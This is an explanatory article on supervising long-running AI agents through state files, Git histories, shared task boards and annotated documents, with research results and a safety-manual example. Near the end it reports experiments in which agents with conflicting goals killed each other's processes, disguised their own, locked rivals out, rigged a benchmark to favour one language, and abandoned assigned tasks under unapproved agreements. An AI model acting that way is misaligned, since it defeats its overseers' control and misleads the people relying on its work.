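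Automated checks confirm that the documents are current and properly linked. An agent also runs regularly to find documents that no longer match the code and propose corrections in pull requests. If a written rule is not enough, the team turns it into a check that the code must pass. Similarly, a short script for the safety manual could compare the evacuation limits in chapter 4 with an approved list and block the PDF build if any differed. This would catch a changed limit even if the agent had not read the rule in that session, as long as it could not edit the script or the list.

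Engineers on the OpenAI team may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents do most of the reviewing. The account is therefore good evidence that agents can work from a repository for months, but it offers much less evidence about whether a person could supervise them by reading the repository. Lopopolo also warns that other teams should not expect the same results unless they invest similarly in tools and structure.

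### A state file for the safety manual

At the end of day one, the state file for the manual might look like this:

```
SAFETY MANUAL: TASK STATE

CONSTRAINTS (only the supervisor changes these)
C1  Keep the evacuation limits in chapter 4 exactly as they are,
    even where the spreadsheet differs.

ITEMS
1  done  Chapters 1-3: use the April figures
2  open  Chapter 4: update wording and contact details
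3  open  Chapters 5-9: use the April figures
4  open  PDF builds without errors

DECISIONS
D1  Use the April figures everywhere except where C1 applies.

QUESTIONS FOR THE SUPERVISOR
(none)

LOG
Day 1, 17:40  Finished item 1. Next: item 2.
```

The file is plain text because the supervisor has to read it every day. JSON might protect it better from careless edits, but it would be more tiring to read, and Git shows such edits in either format.

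The agent works on through the evening. Next morning, the supervisor asks Git for the difference between the version from 17:40 and the latest one. A minus sign marks a line that the agent removed and a plus sign marks one that it added, while the other lines are there for context. Without Git's technical headings, the diff would be:

```
 ITEMS
 1  done  Chapters 1-3: use the April figures
-2  open  Chapter 4: update wording and contact details
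-3  open  Chapters 5-9: use the April figures
+2  done  Chapter 4: update wording and contact details
+3  done  Chapters 5-9: use the April figures
 4  open  PDF builds without errors

QUESTIONS FOR THE SUPERVISOR
-(none)
+Q1  The spreadsheet gives an evacuation time of 10 minutes.
+    Chapter 4 gives 8. I left it at 8 because of C1. Is 8 still right?

 LOG
 Day 1, 17:40  Finished item 1. Next: item 2.
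+Day 1, 20:10  Finished item 2. Raised Q1. Next: item 3.
+Day 1, 22:35  Finished item 3. Next: item 4.
```

The constraint does not appear in the diff because nobody changed it. If the agent had deleted or reworded it, the old wording would appear with a minus sign. The agent noticed that the spreadsheet does not match chapter 4. Because C1 was in its context, it asked a question instead of changing the limit. The supervisor can answer by adding a decision to the file, where the next session will read it. These entries are the agent's own account, so the supervisor should also look at the diff of chapter 4.

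Suppose the supervisor then finds that the agent took the figures for chapters 5 to 9 from the wrong column. If the agent committed each item separately, the supervisor can revert that one commit and keep the work on chapter 4. Git makes a new commit that undoes the old one, so the mistake stays in the history. If the agent updated the state file in the same commit, reverting it also sets item 3 back to "open". If later commits changed the same lines, someone has to decide which version to keep.

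*Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of agent memory, observes that coding agents work on version-controlled files but their memory systems don't use version control. Keeping the state file in the repository gives the agent's notes the same protection as its work.

### Experiments on whether the files help

Standing instructions seem to have little effect on whether agents succeed at ordinary coding tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of model and coding agent on 300 tasks from popular repositories and 138 from lesser-known ones whose developers had written instruction files. On the second set, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, while agent-generated files lowered it by 2%. Either difference could be due to chance. The generated files also raised costs by more than 20%, partly because the agents did more testing and exploring.

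The agents followed the instructions in the files. When a file mentioned a tool called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Many of the files also contained overviews of the repository, but these did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

A smaller study reached a similar result. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three repositories. Claude Code passed in 53% of runs without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex passed in 59% and 57%. With so few tasks, the study could easily have missed even a large effect. Khatri found that the near-misses came from engineering mistakes, which more information about the repository would not have prevented. But one file included a warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude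 Code ran the full set less often and finished about 24% sooner, though on only five tasks.

Neither study tested anything quite like the rule about chapter 4. Both scored agents on whether their code passed tests, and an agent can learn much of what it needs for that from the code. But it cannot learn from the manual that the supervisor wants the limit left at eight minutes. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using instruction files for requirements like this, which the agent would not otherwise find.

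Notes about unfinished work have a clearer benefit. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted an agent at 181 points across 75 coding tasks and had another agent take over. The second agent received the partly changed code, either alone or with the full log of the first agent's actions, a prose summary, or notes under fixed headings. Across three models, agents with a log or notes needed 20% to 59% fewer steps than agents with only the code. Agents without notes needed the most steps when the interruption came just after a first attempt to fix a failed test, because they couldn't tell from the code alone what the first agent had tested or why it had made the change.

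Gains in solved tasks were smaller. With the Qwen model, the success rate rose from 46% with the code alone to 51% with either kind of notes, which could be chance. With Devstral, the weakest of the three models when given only the code, the rate rose from 34% to between 44% and 45%, which probably wasn't chance. Fixed headings worked no better than prose overall, so the main reason to use them is that they make things easier for a person to find. The full log saved the most steps, but it made the opening prompt about nine times as long as the notes did.

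Each of these handovers happened only once, but a long job may involve many. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studied repeated handovers using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one setup, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. The last agents in the chain did about as well as the single agent did after four rounds.

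Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note. In the games with the greatest loss, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of it for the two strongest models when the writers could consult the full record of earlier rounds. Telling the writers to keep a structured record of what they had confirmed and ruled out made little difference.

The games required agents to work out the rules, but a supervisor can state the rule about chapter 4 directly. The result matters more for what the agent learns while working, such as why the PDF sometimes fails to build. It is a good reason to add new log entries without rewriting old ones, and to base any shorter summary on the full log and the Git history.

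*MemTrace* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate record that saves the agent's history and, before the agent reuses an entry, checks whether later changes have made it out of date. With the same model and harness, this record raised the success rate by 21.2 percentage points on one set of coding tasks and by 4.4 on another. The researchers found that saving the history was not enough without these checks, so a plain log may capture only part of the benefit.

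### What files ask of the supervisor

Setting up the files is fairly easy for a programmer. *Long-running Agents*, a commentary on these designs, estimates that a basic version, built with a script and a JSON file, takes an evening. But someone supervising an agent's work on a safety manual may never have used Git, and would have to learn at least what a commit is, how to compare two versions and how to undo a change. A website such as GitHub replaces most of the commands with buttons, but the supervisor still needs to understand the concepts.

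Git can show line-by-line changes in plain text. It can also store Word documents, Excel spreadsheets and PDFs, but without extra tools its diff shows little more than that the file has changed. To follow changes to the evacuation limits, the team would have to keep the manual's text and the figures in plain-text formats and have the script build the PDF from them.

Supervisors spend time reading every day, and they spend more as the agent's output grows. For long scientific projects, Anthropic advises having the agent commit frequently so that a person can monitor progress through Git without interrupting the agent. Frequent commits are each easier to read, but there are more of them. At Anthropic, the number of changes merged each day has grown more than tenfold. A short state file helps the supervisor decide what to read first, if the agent records the important things in it.

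Somebody also has to keep the records current. Typing "actually, use the May figures" into the chat is quicker than editing decision D1, but if nobody copies the message into the file, the agent will go back to the April figures in the next session. A supervisor who edits the file while the agent is working can't assume that the agent will read it again before the next session, so it is safest to change the file and then tell the running agent to reread it. The agent can do most of the clerical work, such as copying a correction from the chat into the file, but the supervisor has to check that it recorded the right rule.

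### How far larger context windows reduce the need

With a window of one million tokens instead of 200,000, the agent could do much more before the first compaction, and the rule about chapter 4 would stay in its context longer. Better models have also made long sessions easier to work in, so Anthropic could stop clearing the context between them.

Very long runs still seem to benefit from fresh starts. *Is this machine playing?*, an experiment from October 2026, left agents running for tens of hours. Compaction kept them within the context window, but after a few hours they became less active and often fell into idle loops. The researchers therefore reset the session every hour, after a five-minute warning to update its memory files. They expect such measures to become unnecessary as agents improve. *InfiAgent* (2026) describes a system that relies even more heavily on files. It keeps plans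 and results in a folder and gives the model only a snapshot of that folder and the most recent actions, typically ten.

Prabaker and Wilson recommend a dated work log and an up-to-date description of the project even for continuous sessions, because compaction loses information and its summaries can drift. Larger context windows could improve these records, since an agent that can read the whole log at once has less need to base its summary on an earlier one. But even with a large window, a new session starts without the previous session's context, and a supervisor checking in on the second day needs something shorter to read than a million tokens of context.

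## A shared board for several agents

A state file works well for one agent at a time. If three agents start on the safety manual together, all three can read the file, see that item 3 is open and begin revising chapters 5 to 9. The supervisor returns in the evening to three versions of the same chapters and no PDF. To divide the work, the agents need a shared record, or blackboard.

### Blackboards before language models

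Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, the best-known early blackboard system, in the 1970s to understand spoken requests for documents. One part of the program proposed syllables from the sound, another proposed words from the syllables, and a third held the rules for which words could follow one another. None could work out a sentence alone, so each part posted its guesses on a shared record, with a rating of how likely they were, and the others built on them or posted rival guesses. Because the parts never called one another directly, the researchers could add or remove one without rewriting the rest.

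In a 1986 survey, Penny Nii compared blackboard systems to a group of people silently assembling a jigsaw puzzle on a large blackboard. Each person watches the puzzle grow and adds a piece when it fits. If only one person can reach the board at a time, somebody has to choose who goes next. In a blackboard system, a control component makes that choice. Hearsay-II's scheduler, for example, ranked the possible next steps and ran the most promising one. In 1985 Barbara Hayes-Roth proposed putting the control decisions on a blackboard as well, so that the system could revise its strategy as it worked. Anyone reading such a board could see what the system was trying to do next as well as what it had found.

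### What language models changed

Each specialist in Hearsay-II did one narrow task. Today a single language model can fill every role, with a different prompt for each, and the entries on the board can be ordinary sentences that a supervisor can read.

*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a system close to the original design. Its agents include a planner, a critic, a decider and a "conflict-resolver", which looks for contradictions among the entries and names the agents responsible. The agents communicate only through the board and have no separate memories, since the board already holds everything they have written. The control component is also a language model. In each cycle, it reads the question, the board and a description of each agent's abilities, then chooses which agents act.

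Other systems let the agents decide when to contribute. *ARIADNE* (2026), which uses a blackboard to write programs for coding contests, reviews this work and says that letting agents choose makes teams more flexible and easier to enlarge. It also cites evidence that posting intermediate reasoning on a board makes each agent less likely to have only a fragment of the information. Both findings are about how well the agents work together, not whether a person can follow them.

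For a supervisor, it matters whether the agents can also communicate outside the shared board. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of how agents communicate, counts MetaGPT as a blackboard system because its agents post status updates, code and solutions in one place. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes MetaGPT from blackboard systems because MetaGPT uses its shared pool only as an aid to storage. According to *Claude Code Swarms*, agents in Claude Code's team mode share a task list that tracks dependencies, but each agent also has an inbox for messages from the others. A supervisor who reads only the task list could miss an agreement that two agents reached by message.

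The control component can also be a person. *How to Use GitHub as Long-Term Memory for Coding Agents* describes a setup where agents read and write tasks in an issue tracker and a person decides which agent works next.

### A board that ten engineers made by accident

*An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes how ten engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks ended up with a blackboard without planning one. In a four-day exercise, they built a system for a simulated airline that works out which flights to cancel and which planes to swap when an aircraft breaks down or a crew member falls ill.

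All the agents worked in one repository from one specification with numbered sections. The engineers had told them to write plans linked to those sections, keep the plans in the repository and update them as they worked. So many agents were changing the code that builds began to fail, and the engineers then told them to commit continually and bring in everyone else's latest changes each time. Because the plans were in the same repository, every agent now also got the others' latest plans.

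The agents began to coordinate through the plans. One was writing the evaluator, which decides whether a proposed recovery breaks any of the airline's constraints. Another was writing the search for possible recoveries, which needed the evaluator. When one agent marked a line of a plan as in progress, the other left that line alone. When the first agent finished, the second could see that it could proceed, and found notes on how the first had done the work. The engineers then used this deliberately, telling an agent to watch the repository for a cost model that somebody else was building and to integrate it when it arrived, and the agent did.

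The arrangement broke down because the frequent commits overloaded the system that tests every change. The engineers told the agents to push only larger, coherent pieces of work, which ended the steady flow of progress reports. Edwards-Alexander concludes that a board should be separate from source control, and has started building one. That seems right, because agents need to update a board whenever they start or finish something, but they should share code only when it is ready. The account has no measurements. Edwards-Alexander also doubts that the team could reliably get agents to repeat the behaviour, even though the team traced it to a single prompt.

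### Claims, leases and merging

Suppose that three agents had shared the safety manual from the start. At 14:25 on day one, their board might look like this:

| Task | Needs first | Agent | Lease ends | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chapters 1–3: use the April figures | – | A | – | Done |
| 2. Chapter 4: update wording and contacts | – | A | 14:50 | In progress |
| 3. Chapters 5–9: use the April figures | – | B | 14:45 | In progress |
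| 4. Build the PDF | 1, 2, 3 | – | – | Waiting |

An agent claims a task by putting its name beside it. Checking that the task is free and writing the name have to happen as one step. Otherwise, agents B and C could both see that task 3 is free and then both claim it. A database prevents this with a transaction, a group of operations that takes effect as a whole or not at all. In Git, an agent can commit its claim and push it to the shared repository. If another agent has already pushed a claim to the same task, Git rejects the second agent's push until it fetches the latest version, which shows that the task is taken.

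A permanent claim would block a task if the agent holding it crashed, so many systems use a lease, which is a claim that expires unless the agent renews it. Agent A renewed its half-hour lease on task 2 at 14:20. If it crashes at 14:25, another agent can take the task at 14:50, 25 minutes later. A five-minute lease would shorten that delay, but if agent A spent ten minutes on one slow command, its lease would expire while it was still working, and a second agent could start editing chapter 4 at the same time.

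Task 4 depends on the other three, so it shouldn't be available on the board yet. Agent C has nothing to do unless somebody splits task 3 into chapters, but agents working on related pieces may make incompatible choices. In the project that *How to Use GitHub as Long-Term Memory for Coding Agents* describes, two coding tasks each produced their own version of a shared component, and the later task overwrote the earlier one's working code to make the program compile. The remedy was to add an earlier task that defined how other code would call the component. Tasks took 20 to 34 turns without such a definition and 4 to 10 with one, according to the project's logs.

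When an agent finishes a task, it marks it as done, which releases any tasks that were waiting for it. A false "done" does more damage here than in a single agent's state file, because another agent will start building on the unfinished work.

The agents also have to combine their work. Each usually edits its own copy of the files so that half-finished changes don't disturb the others, then merges the result into the shared version. Git reports a conflict if two agents have changed the same line, but it compares only text. If agent B adds a reference to "the table on page 31" while agent A's changes push that table to page 33, Git will merge both changes without reporting a conflict, and the manual will send readers to the wrong page.

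### How much each part contributes

Sarkar (2026) built a task tracker called grite and used it to test leases and shared records separately in *Before the Pull Request*. Grite keeps its records inside Git but apart from the project's own files, so an agent can update the board without changing any code.

The agents in the experiment were simple programs, not language models. Each one repeatedly picked a task from a fixed pool, worked on it and marked it as closed. Sarkar compared three conditions. In the first, agents picked tasks freely. In the second, an agent had to obtain a lease before starting, and backed off if another agent held it. In the third, agents also looked up which tasks their teammates had completed and skipped those. Sarkar ran each condition with between 2 and 32 agents. With 32, the averages were:

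| Condition | Completions that repeated a finished task | Conflicting edits | Distinct tasks completed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Leases only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Leases and shared task state | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

Leases alone stop two agents from doing the same job at the same time, but not one after the other, because a lease lasts only while an agent is working. Suppose agent B claims chapters 5 to 9, finishes them and releases the lease. Agent C then finds that nobody holds those chapters and claims them, because it has no record that the work is complete.

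In a second run, which Sarkar designed to produce many collisions, agents that had only leases repeated finished tasks 180 times, compared with 36 for agents with no coordination. They also made more conflicting edits, 192 against 104, although leases had reduced conflicts in the main experiment. On 128 occasions, an agent was refused one lease after another. Adding shared task state cut the repeated tasks to zero, the conflicting edits to 12 and the strings of refusals to 12. Leases without a record of finished work may therefore be worse than no coordination when many agents compete for a few tasks.

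The 0% is less impressive than it looks, because Sarkar programmed the agents in the third condition to always skip completed tasks, which left them almost no way to repeat one. A language model might not check the board, or might redo a teammate's finished chapter. Agents can also ignore Grite's leases, which are advisory, and Sarkar has not yet measured how often real agents would. The tasks were abstract units of equal standing, with no code or text. The measure of duplication also misses partial overlap, such as two agents researching the same regulation for different chapters. Sarkar acknowledges that the effect sizes will differ for real agents and plans a study with them. The finding about leases is more likely to carry over, because it follows from what a lease records.

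Sarkar also tested what happens when agents write to the record at the same moment. Many trackers keep each task as one record in a file. Suppose agents A and B both open the record for chapter 4. A adds the label "needs diagram" and saves, then B adds "check with fire officer" and saves. B's copy didn't include A's label, so saving it erases that label, and neither agent gets an error. Grite instead stores each change as a separate event in a log that agents can add to but not rewrite. Every copy of the tracker sorts the events in the same order and rebuilds the task from them, which keeps both labels. In hundreds of randomly generated tests, copies that had received the same events always ended up identical, whatever order the events arrived in.

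This works for labels and comments because a task can have several of each. But a task can have only one status, so the latest change replaces the earlier one. If the supervisor marks chapter 4 as blocked and an agent marks it as done a second later, the board shows "done". The supervisor's entry is still in the log, but somebody has to look for it.

Such a log also contains information that a supervisor would never find in the finished work. If three agents revise the same chapter and two give up, only one pull request appears, and it doesn't show the abandoned attempts. Sarkar cites a collection of more than 456,000 pull requests from five coding agents, which produce them faster than people do but have fewer of them accepted. Sarkar suspects that poor coordination explains part of that gap, though the experiment didn't test this.

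### The Fermat teams

In mathematics, much larger teams of real agents have worked from shared records. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, but dozens of agents had to write out every step in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. They wrote 13 million lines in 11 days.

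Their first attempts failed. After some early success, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University. Two of its members helped build Prove2Me, the platform that Anthropic then adopted. Prove2Me's shared record is a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof relies on. Any agent could split a hard statement into parts, and the others could query the graph for unproved parts that were ready to work on. Each statement also had a plain-language description, so an agent could search for a result before trying to prove it. *Prove2Me* (2026), the paper that introduced the platform, describes the platform's library of proved results as immutable, which means agents don't need to check whether a result they rely on has changed.

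Earlier attempts at the same goal had failed, so the success after the move is good evidence that the record helped. The comparison isn't clean, though, because Prove2Me also made Lean run faster, and about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof came from the failed attempts.

The researcher in charge, Tianyi Peng, gave only occasional directions, such as to "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". To give such a direction, a person has to know which major theorems are still unproved, and a graph of statements makes that fairly easy to find out. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* also charts the running total of proved theorems, which reached about 30,000. This total is less useful for giving directions because it shows that the agents were busy but not how much they had left to prove.

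In November, Anthropic repeated the proof with 1,000 agents and neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to steer them. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes the run, which differed from the first in several ways:

| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | One lead and 999 helpers |
| Shared record | Prove2Me's graph of statements | A general-purpose database and a Git repository |
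| Direction during the run | Occasional instructions from a researcher | Automatic reminders of the time left |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output from the model | About 6 billion tokens | One-third as much |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | One-seventh as long |

The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. The Git repository held the proof files and plans. Anthropic chose a standard database partly because its transactions could handle 1,000 agents writing at once, and partly because Claude could already use one. Anthropic told the lead agent to divide the work and the helpers to expect assignments, but gave no other guidance on how to organise the team.

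Each agent had its own simulated computer, partly because a single shared machine had reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart when memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Agents submitted each finished proof to the shared repository, where a grader checked it.

A supervisor can query a database like this to find, for example, which tasks an agent claimed more than two hours ago and has not finished. Finding that out from 1,000 chat threads would be impractical. But nobody could read all the notes or approve each command as it came up, so Anthropic relied on automatic controls. The agents had no internet access, one program checked each command and file edit before it ran, and another reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

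The November result shows that agents can now coordinate through general-purpose tools at this scale. It doesn't show that a plain database is better than Prove2Me. The agents ran on a newer model, and they started with a list of 60 statements that marked out the route, the definitions they needed and 47 smaller results from the September proof. The run took about a ninth of the time but used at least ten times as many agents.

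Both teams could also rely on Lean to reject faulty proofs, a check that most supervisors lack. When the record showed a theorem as proved, the other agents could safely build on it, and nobody had to read 13 million lines to believe the result. People still had to make sure that the agents had proved the right statement, which Anthropic did by comparing it with the version in Lean's main library. No equivalent of Lean exists for checking the advice in a safety manual. Even in mathematics, extracting insights that people can understand from machine-written proofs is an unsolved problem, according to *Prove2Me*.

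Some boards are public. Since 22 November, a design-tool company called Brilliant has run a website that shows agents working on P versus NP, the open problem of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, reports that after about twenty hours the site's counters showed 117 agents, 5,369 sessions, 457 lemmas (intermediate results) checked by Lean and five refuted claims. That is about one checked lemma for every 12 sessions. Maier points out that none of this means the answer is any closer. If the agents had a proposed proof, a supervisor would learn more from a board that listed its missing parts.

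### Where coordination still fails

Agents can fail to coordinate even when they have a shared space. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports several experiments in which agents had a forum, a repository or both and still interfered with one another.

The agents did reasonably well when their tasks were independent. In one experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. One group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately with the same model found 21. That group used about four times as much computation, though, and searched parts of the code that the separate agents were told to leave alone. On the parts that both searched, the two methods used similar amounts of computation per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the two methods together found more than either did alone.

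Building something together was harder. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to create a fantasy game in 12 hours, using a forum and a shared repository. Larger teams merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the drop was steepest for the older models. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both left most of them unfinished. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged far more of their work, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still merged most of their work.

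The games were poor under every model, even when Anthropic assigned roles or put one agent in charge, but a supervisor looking only at the merge rate would have judged Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview to be good at teamwork. Agents may do better when the goal is easier to check. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that shared a codebase and produced a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler could build the Linux operating system, a demanding test that, unlike judging whether a game is fun, doesn't depend on opinion.

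Agents that share a model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their Git branch the same name. Other agents, which had to share a job queue and had no other way to coordinate, flooded it with automatic requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the queue accepted 117. Assigning tasks one by one, or starting agents at slightly different times, would avoid some of these collisions. Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents could agree on rules for the queue would also help, but says this depends on how inclined the model is to cooperate.

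A board also doesn't help with information that agents don't post. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, and facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. In the groups, the agent with the decisive fact sometimes didn't mention it, and sometimes gave way once the others seemed to agree. In the safety manual example, the agent reading the building survey might be the only one to learn that a stair is closed. If it doesn't post that on the board, the agent updating the evacuation routes will send people down that stair.

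Agents may also fail to read what others have written before they act. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of users who shared a resource, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four of their settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. For the food orders, blocking an agent from placing the order until it had read its messages rescued more failed orders than rerunning the task. A board could similarly refuse a claim from an agent that has not read the latest constraints. When agents shared a budget, having a leader and clearly stated priorities helped.

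The most serious failures came from contradictory instructions. Anthropic told three agents to move the same program to a new language, but gave each a different language and didn't mention the others. The agents soon assumed somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's processes, disguised their own and in many runs locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the rest.

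A board that listed each agent's goal would have exposed the contradiction before any of them started, and a person could have decided which language to use. Without one, some of the Mythos 5 agents settled it themselves with a contest to see which version ran best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up their assigned jobs. If each agent had been working for a different supervisor, two of the supervisors would have come back to find that their agent had dropped its task under an agreement no person had approved.

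## Workspaces built around the documents being produced

A board can show that chapter 4 is finished, but the supervisor still has to open the manual to judge whether the chapter is right. In an asset-centred workspace, the manual is the main screen. Instructions, questions and proposed changes appear beside the text they concern, and any chat box sits to one side.

### Instructions attached to a passage

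The supervisor can highlight a passage, such as the warning about lifts, and type "shorten this" instead of describing the passage in a chat message. The software sends the highlighted words to the model with the request, so the model doesn't have to guess which warning the supervisor means. In Canvas, an editing pane in ChatGPT, users can highlight the section they want the model to focus on and can also edit the text themselves, according to OpenAI's *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT*.

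Highlighting a passage protects the rest of the document if the software replaces only the highlighted words. But if the agent writes out the whole chapter again and the software swaps in the new version, the supervisor has to recheck all of it, as Lauritzen's lawyer did with the contract.

A comment is a note attached to a passage. People and agents can reply to it, and someone marks it as resolved once they have dealt with it. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2025) describes a shared editor in which co-writers can assign an agent a task in a comment. The agent also replies in a comment, so the whole team can see how its members are using AI. In the study, participants regarded the profiles that defined each agent as personal territory, but shared the agents and their output.

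Many word processors also let an author suggest a change without making it. The old words appear crossed out beside the new ones until somebody accepts or rejects the suggestion. When an agent works this way, the supervisor gets something like a pull request for each sentence without having to learn Git. The supervisor can accept the new contact details in chapter 4 and reject a new evacuation time two lines below. In a chat, the supervisor often has to approve an action before seeing its result, whereas a suggested edit shows the exact result in its place. But an agent that revises all 60 pages may leave hundreds of suggestions, and the supervisor can accept them all with one click without reading them.

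The supervisor can sometimes fix an error fastest by typing the correction. *Beyond Conversation* (Kozera, 2025), a talk by the head of a company that sells background agents, distinguishes between changing an agent's output and repairing the logic behind it. For example, if the supervisor corrects a figure in chapter 6 of the manual but leaves the wrong figure in the spreadsheet, the next update may bring the error back.

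### Direct manipulation and workspace awareness

Working on a visible object is a much older idea than language models. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" for software that keeps the object of interest on screen, lets people act on it by pointing instead of typing commands, and makes each action quick, visible and easy to reverse. One of his examples was the full-screen text editor. In the line editors that preceded it, a person typed a command to change a numbered line, then often another to see the result. Describing a paragraph to an agent in a chat and waiting for a new draft is a little like using a line editor.

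A text box is still worth keeping in the workspace because some requests are easier to put into words. The supervisor can easily point at one warning about lifts, but it is easier to type "every warning that mentions lifts" than to point at each one.

Shneiderman's principles also assume that the object changes only when the user changes it. A document that an agent is editing can change without the user doing anything, much as it can when a colleague is working on it. Carl Gutwin and Saul Greenberg, who studied people using shared screens, used the term "workspace awareness" for what people need to know to coordinate in this situation. They need an up-to-date sense of who else is in the workspace, what they are doing and where. They may also need to know how something reached its present state.

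Some workspaces show an agent's position with a cursor or an icon beside the paragraph it is reading or editing. A supervisor who is watching can then see, for example, that the agent has moved on to chapter 4. A supervisor who has been away overnight needs a history instead, such as a list of changes that shows who made each one.

### The evacuation limits as a comment

In an asset-centred workspace, the supervisor of the safety manual could attach the rule to the table it protects. By the evening of day one, that part of chapter 4 might look like this:

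```
CHAPTER 4: EVACUATION LIMITS

Area             Longest time allowed
Main building    8 minutes
Workshop         5 minutes

  COMMENT on this table                                  [open]

  Supervisor, day 1, 09:10
  Do not change these limits, even where the spreadsheet differs.

  Agent, day 1, 19:50
  The spreadsheet gives 10 minutes for the main building.
  I left it at 8. Is 8 still right?
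```

The supervisor can answer the agent's question without searching for the figure, because the table is directly above the question. The comment is stored in the document, so compaction can't delete it. A deputy who has never seen the original conversation will find the rule when they open the chapter.

An agent will see a comment in a document only if the harness passes comments to the model along with the text. Some tools extract only the plain text. If a comment says to leave an out-of-date figure in a table unchanged, an agent using one of these tools would see the figure but not the instruction.

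The comment can also become detached from the text it refers to. A document editor has to record which words a comment belongs to and keep track of them as the surrounding text changes. If the agent deletes the table and inserts a new one, those words no longer exist, and the editor may hide the comment or move it to a separate list. The agent could therefore break the rule and remove it from view in the same edit. Somebody could also hide the rule by marking the comment as resolved after answering the question about the main building, because many editors hide resolved comments.

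Rules that apply in several places are harder to attach to the text as comments. If a training exercise in chapter 7 repeats the eight-minute limit, an agent working there may never read the comment in chapter 4. An instruction such as "Use the April figures everywhere" doesn't belong to any one passage, so it is better kept in a requirements file.

The agent can ignore a comment, so a supervisor who wants firmer protection could lock the table or let the agent suggest edits but not make them. If an agent limited to suggestions ignored the comment, its change would appear as a crossed-out "8" and a new "10" beside the instruction not to change the limits.

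### A structured analysis beside the chat

In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prepare better for a negotiation with a lasting, structured analysis than with chat alone. They recruited 800 participants online, without seeking professional negotiators, to represent a fictional aid organisation that wanted to bring food to a refugee camp. A militia commander controlled access to the camp and wanted rations for the militia and their families.

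Participants had 15 minutes to study 15 documents of about 7,000 words in total, some of them incomplete or contradictory. The documents then disappeared. Participants had up to 17 minutes to answer ten written questions, for example about what each side could not concede, and could consult whatever notes, chat or analysis their interface had kept. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four interfaces:

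| Interface | What it offered besides the documents | Participants analysed | Share who completed the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | A notepad | 181 | 48.3% |
| Chat | A notepad and an AI assistant that could read all the documents | 260 | 54.6% |
| Prefilled analysis | The assistant and a finished analysis written by AI | 206 | 45.1% |
| Gradually built analysis | The assistant and an empty analysis, which AI filled in from the conversation | 153 | 44.9% |

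Both analyses used headings from a field manual for humanitarian negotiators. They separated each side's demands from the concerns behind them, listed where the sides agreed and disagreed, and set out a workable deal and its limits. In the version built gradually, later changes appeared as revisions the participant could apply or reject, like suggested edits in a document.

Two experienced negotiators listed the points that good answers could include, and an AI model scored each answer by how many it covered. Participants with any of the AI interfaces scored 3.65 percentage points higher than those without AI. Those using either structured version scored 2.36 points higher than those using chat alone (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 4.61). This gain is small compared with the variation between people, and the interval almost reaches zero. The clearest improvements over chat were in identifying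 the main conflicts and the commander's non-negotiable demands.

The structure did not help people foresee what could go wrong with the deal they proposed. It also weakened their sense that the preparation was their own work, which was already weaker with AI than without. Their sense of control over the process was about the same with every interface.

About 91% of the people whose structured analysis was built gradually used the assistant, compared with 63% of those given a finished analysis and 82% of those with chat alone. They also asked for a wider range of analysis, such as comparing the two sides' positions, whereas people in the other groups more often asked for help with reading the documents. They rated the effort of preparing at 6.17 out of 7, slightly lower than the 6.55 from people given the finished analysis. Their coverage was 3.19 points higher, but that difference could be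 due to chance.

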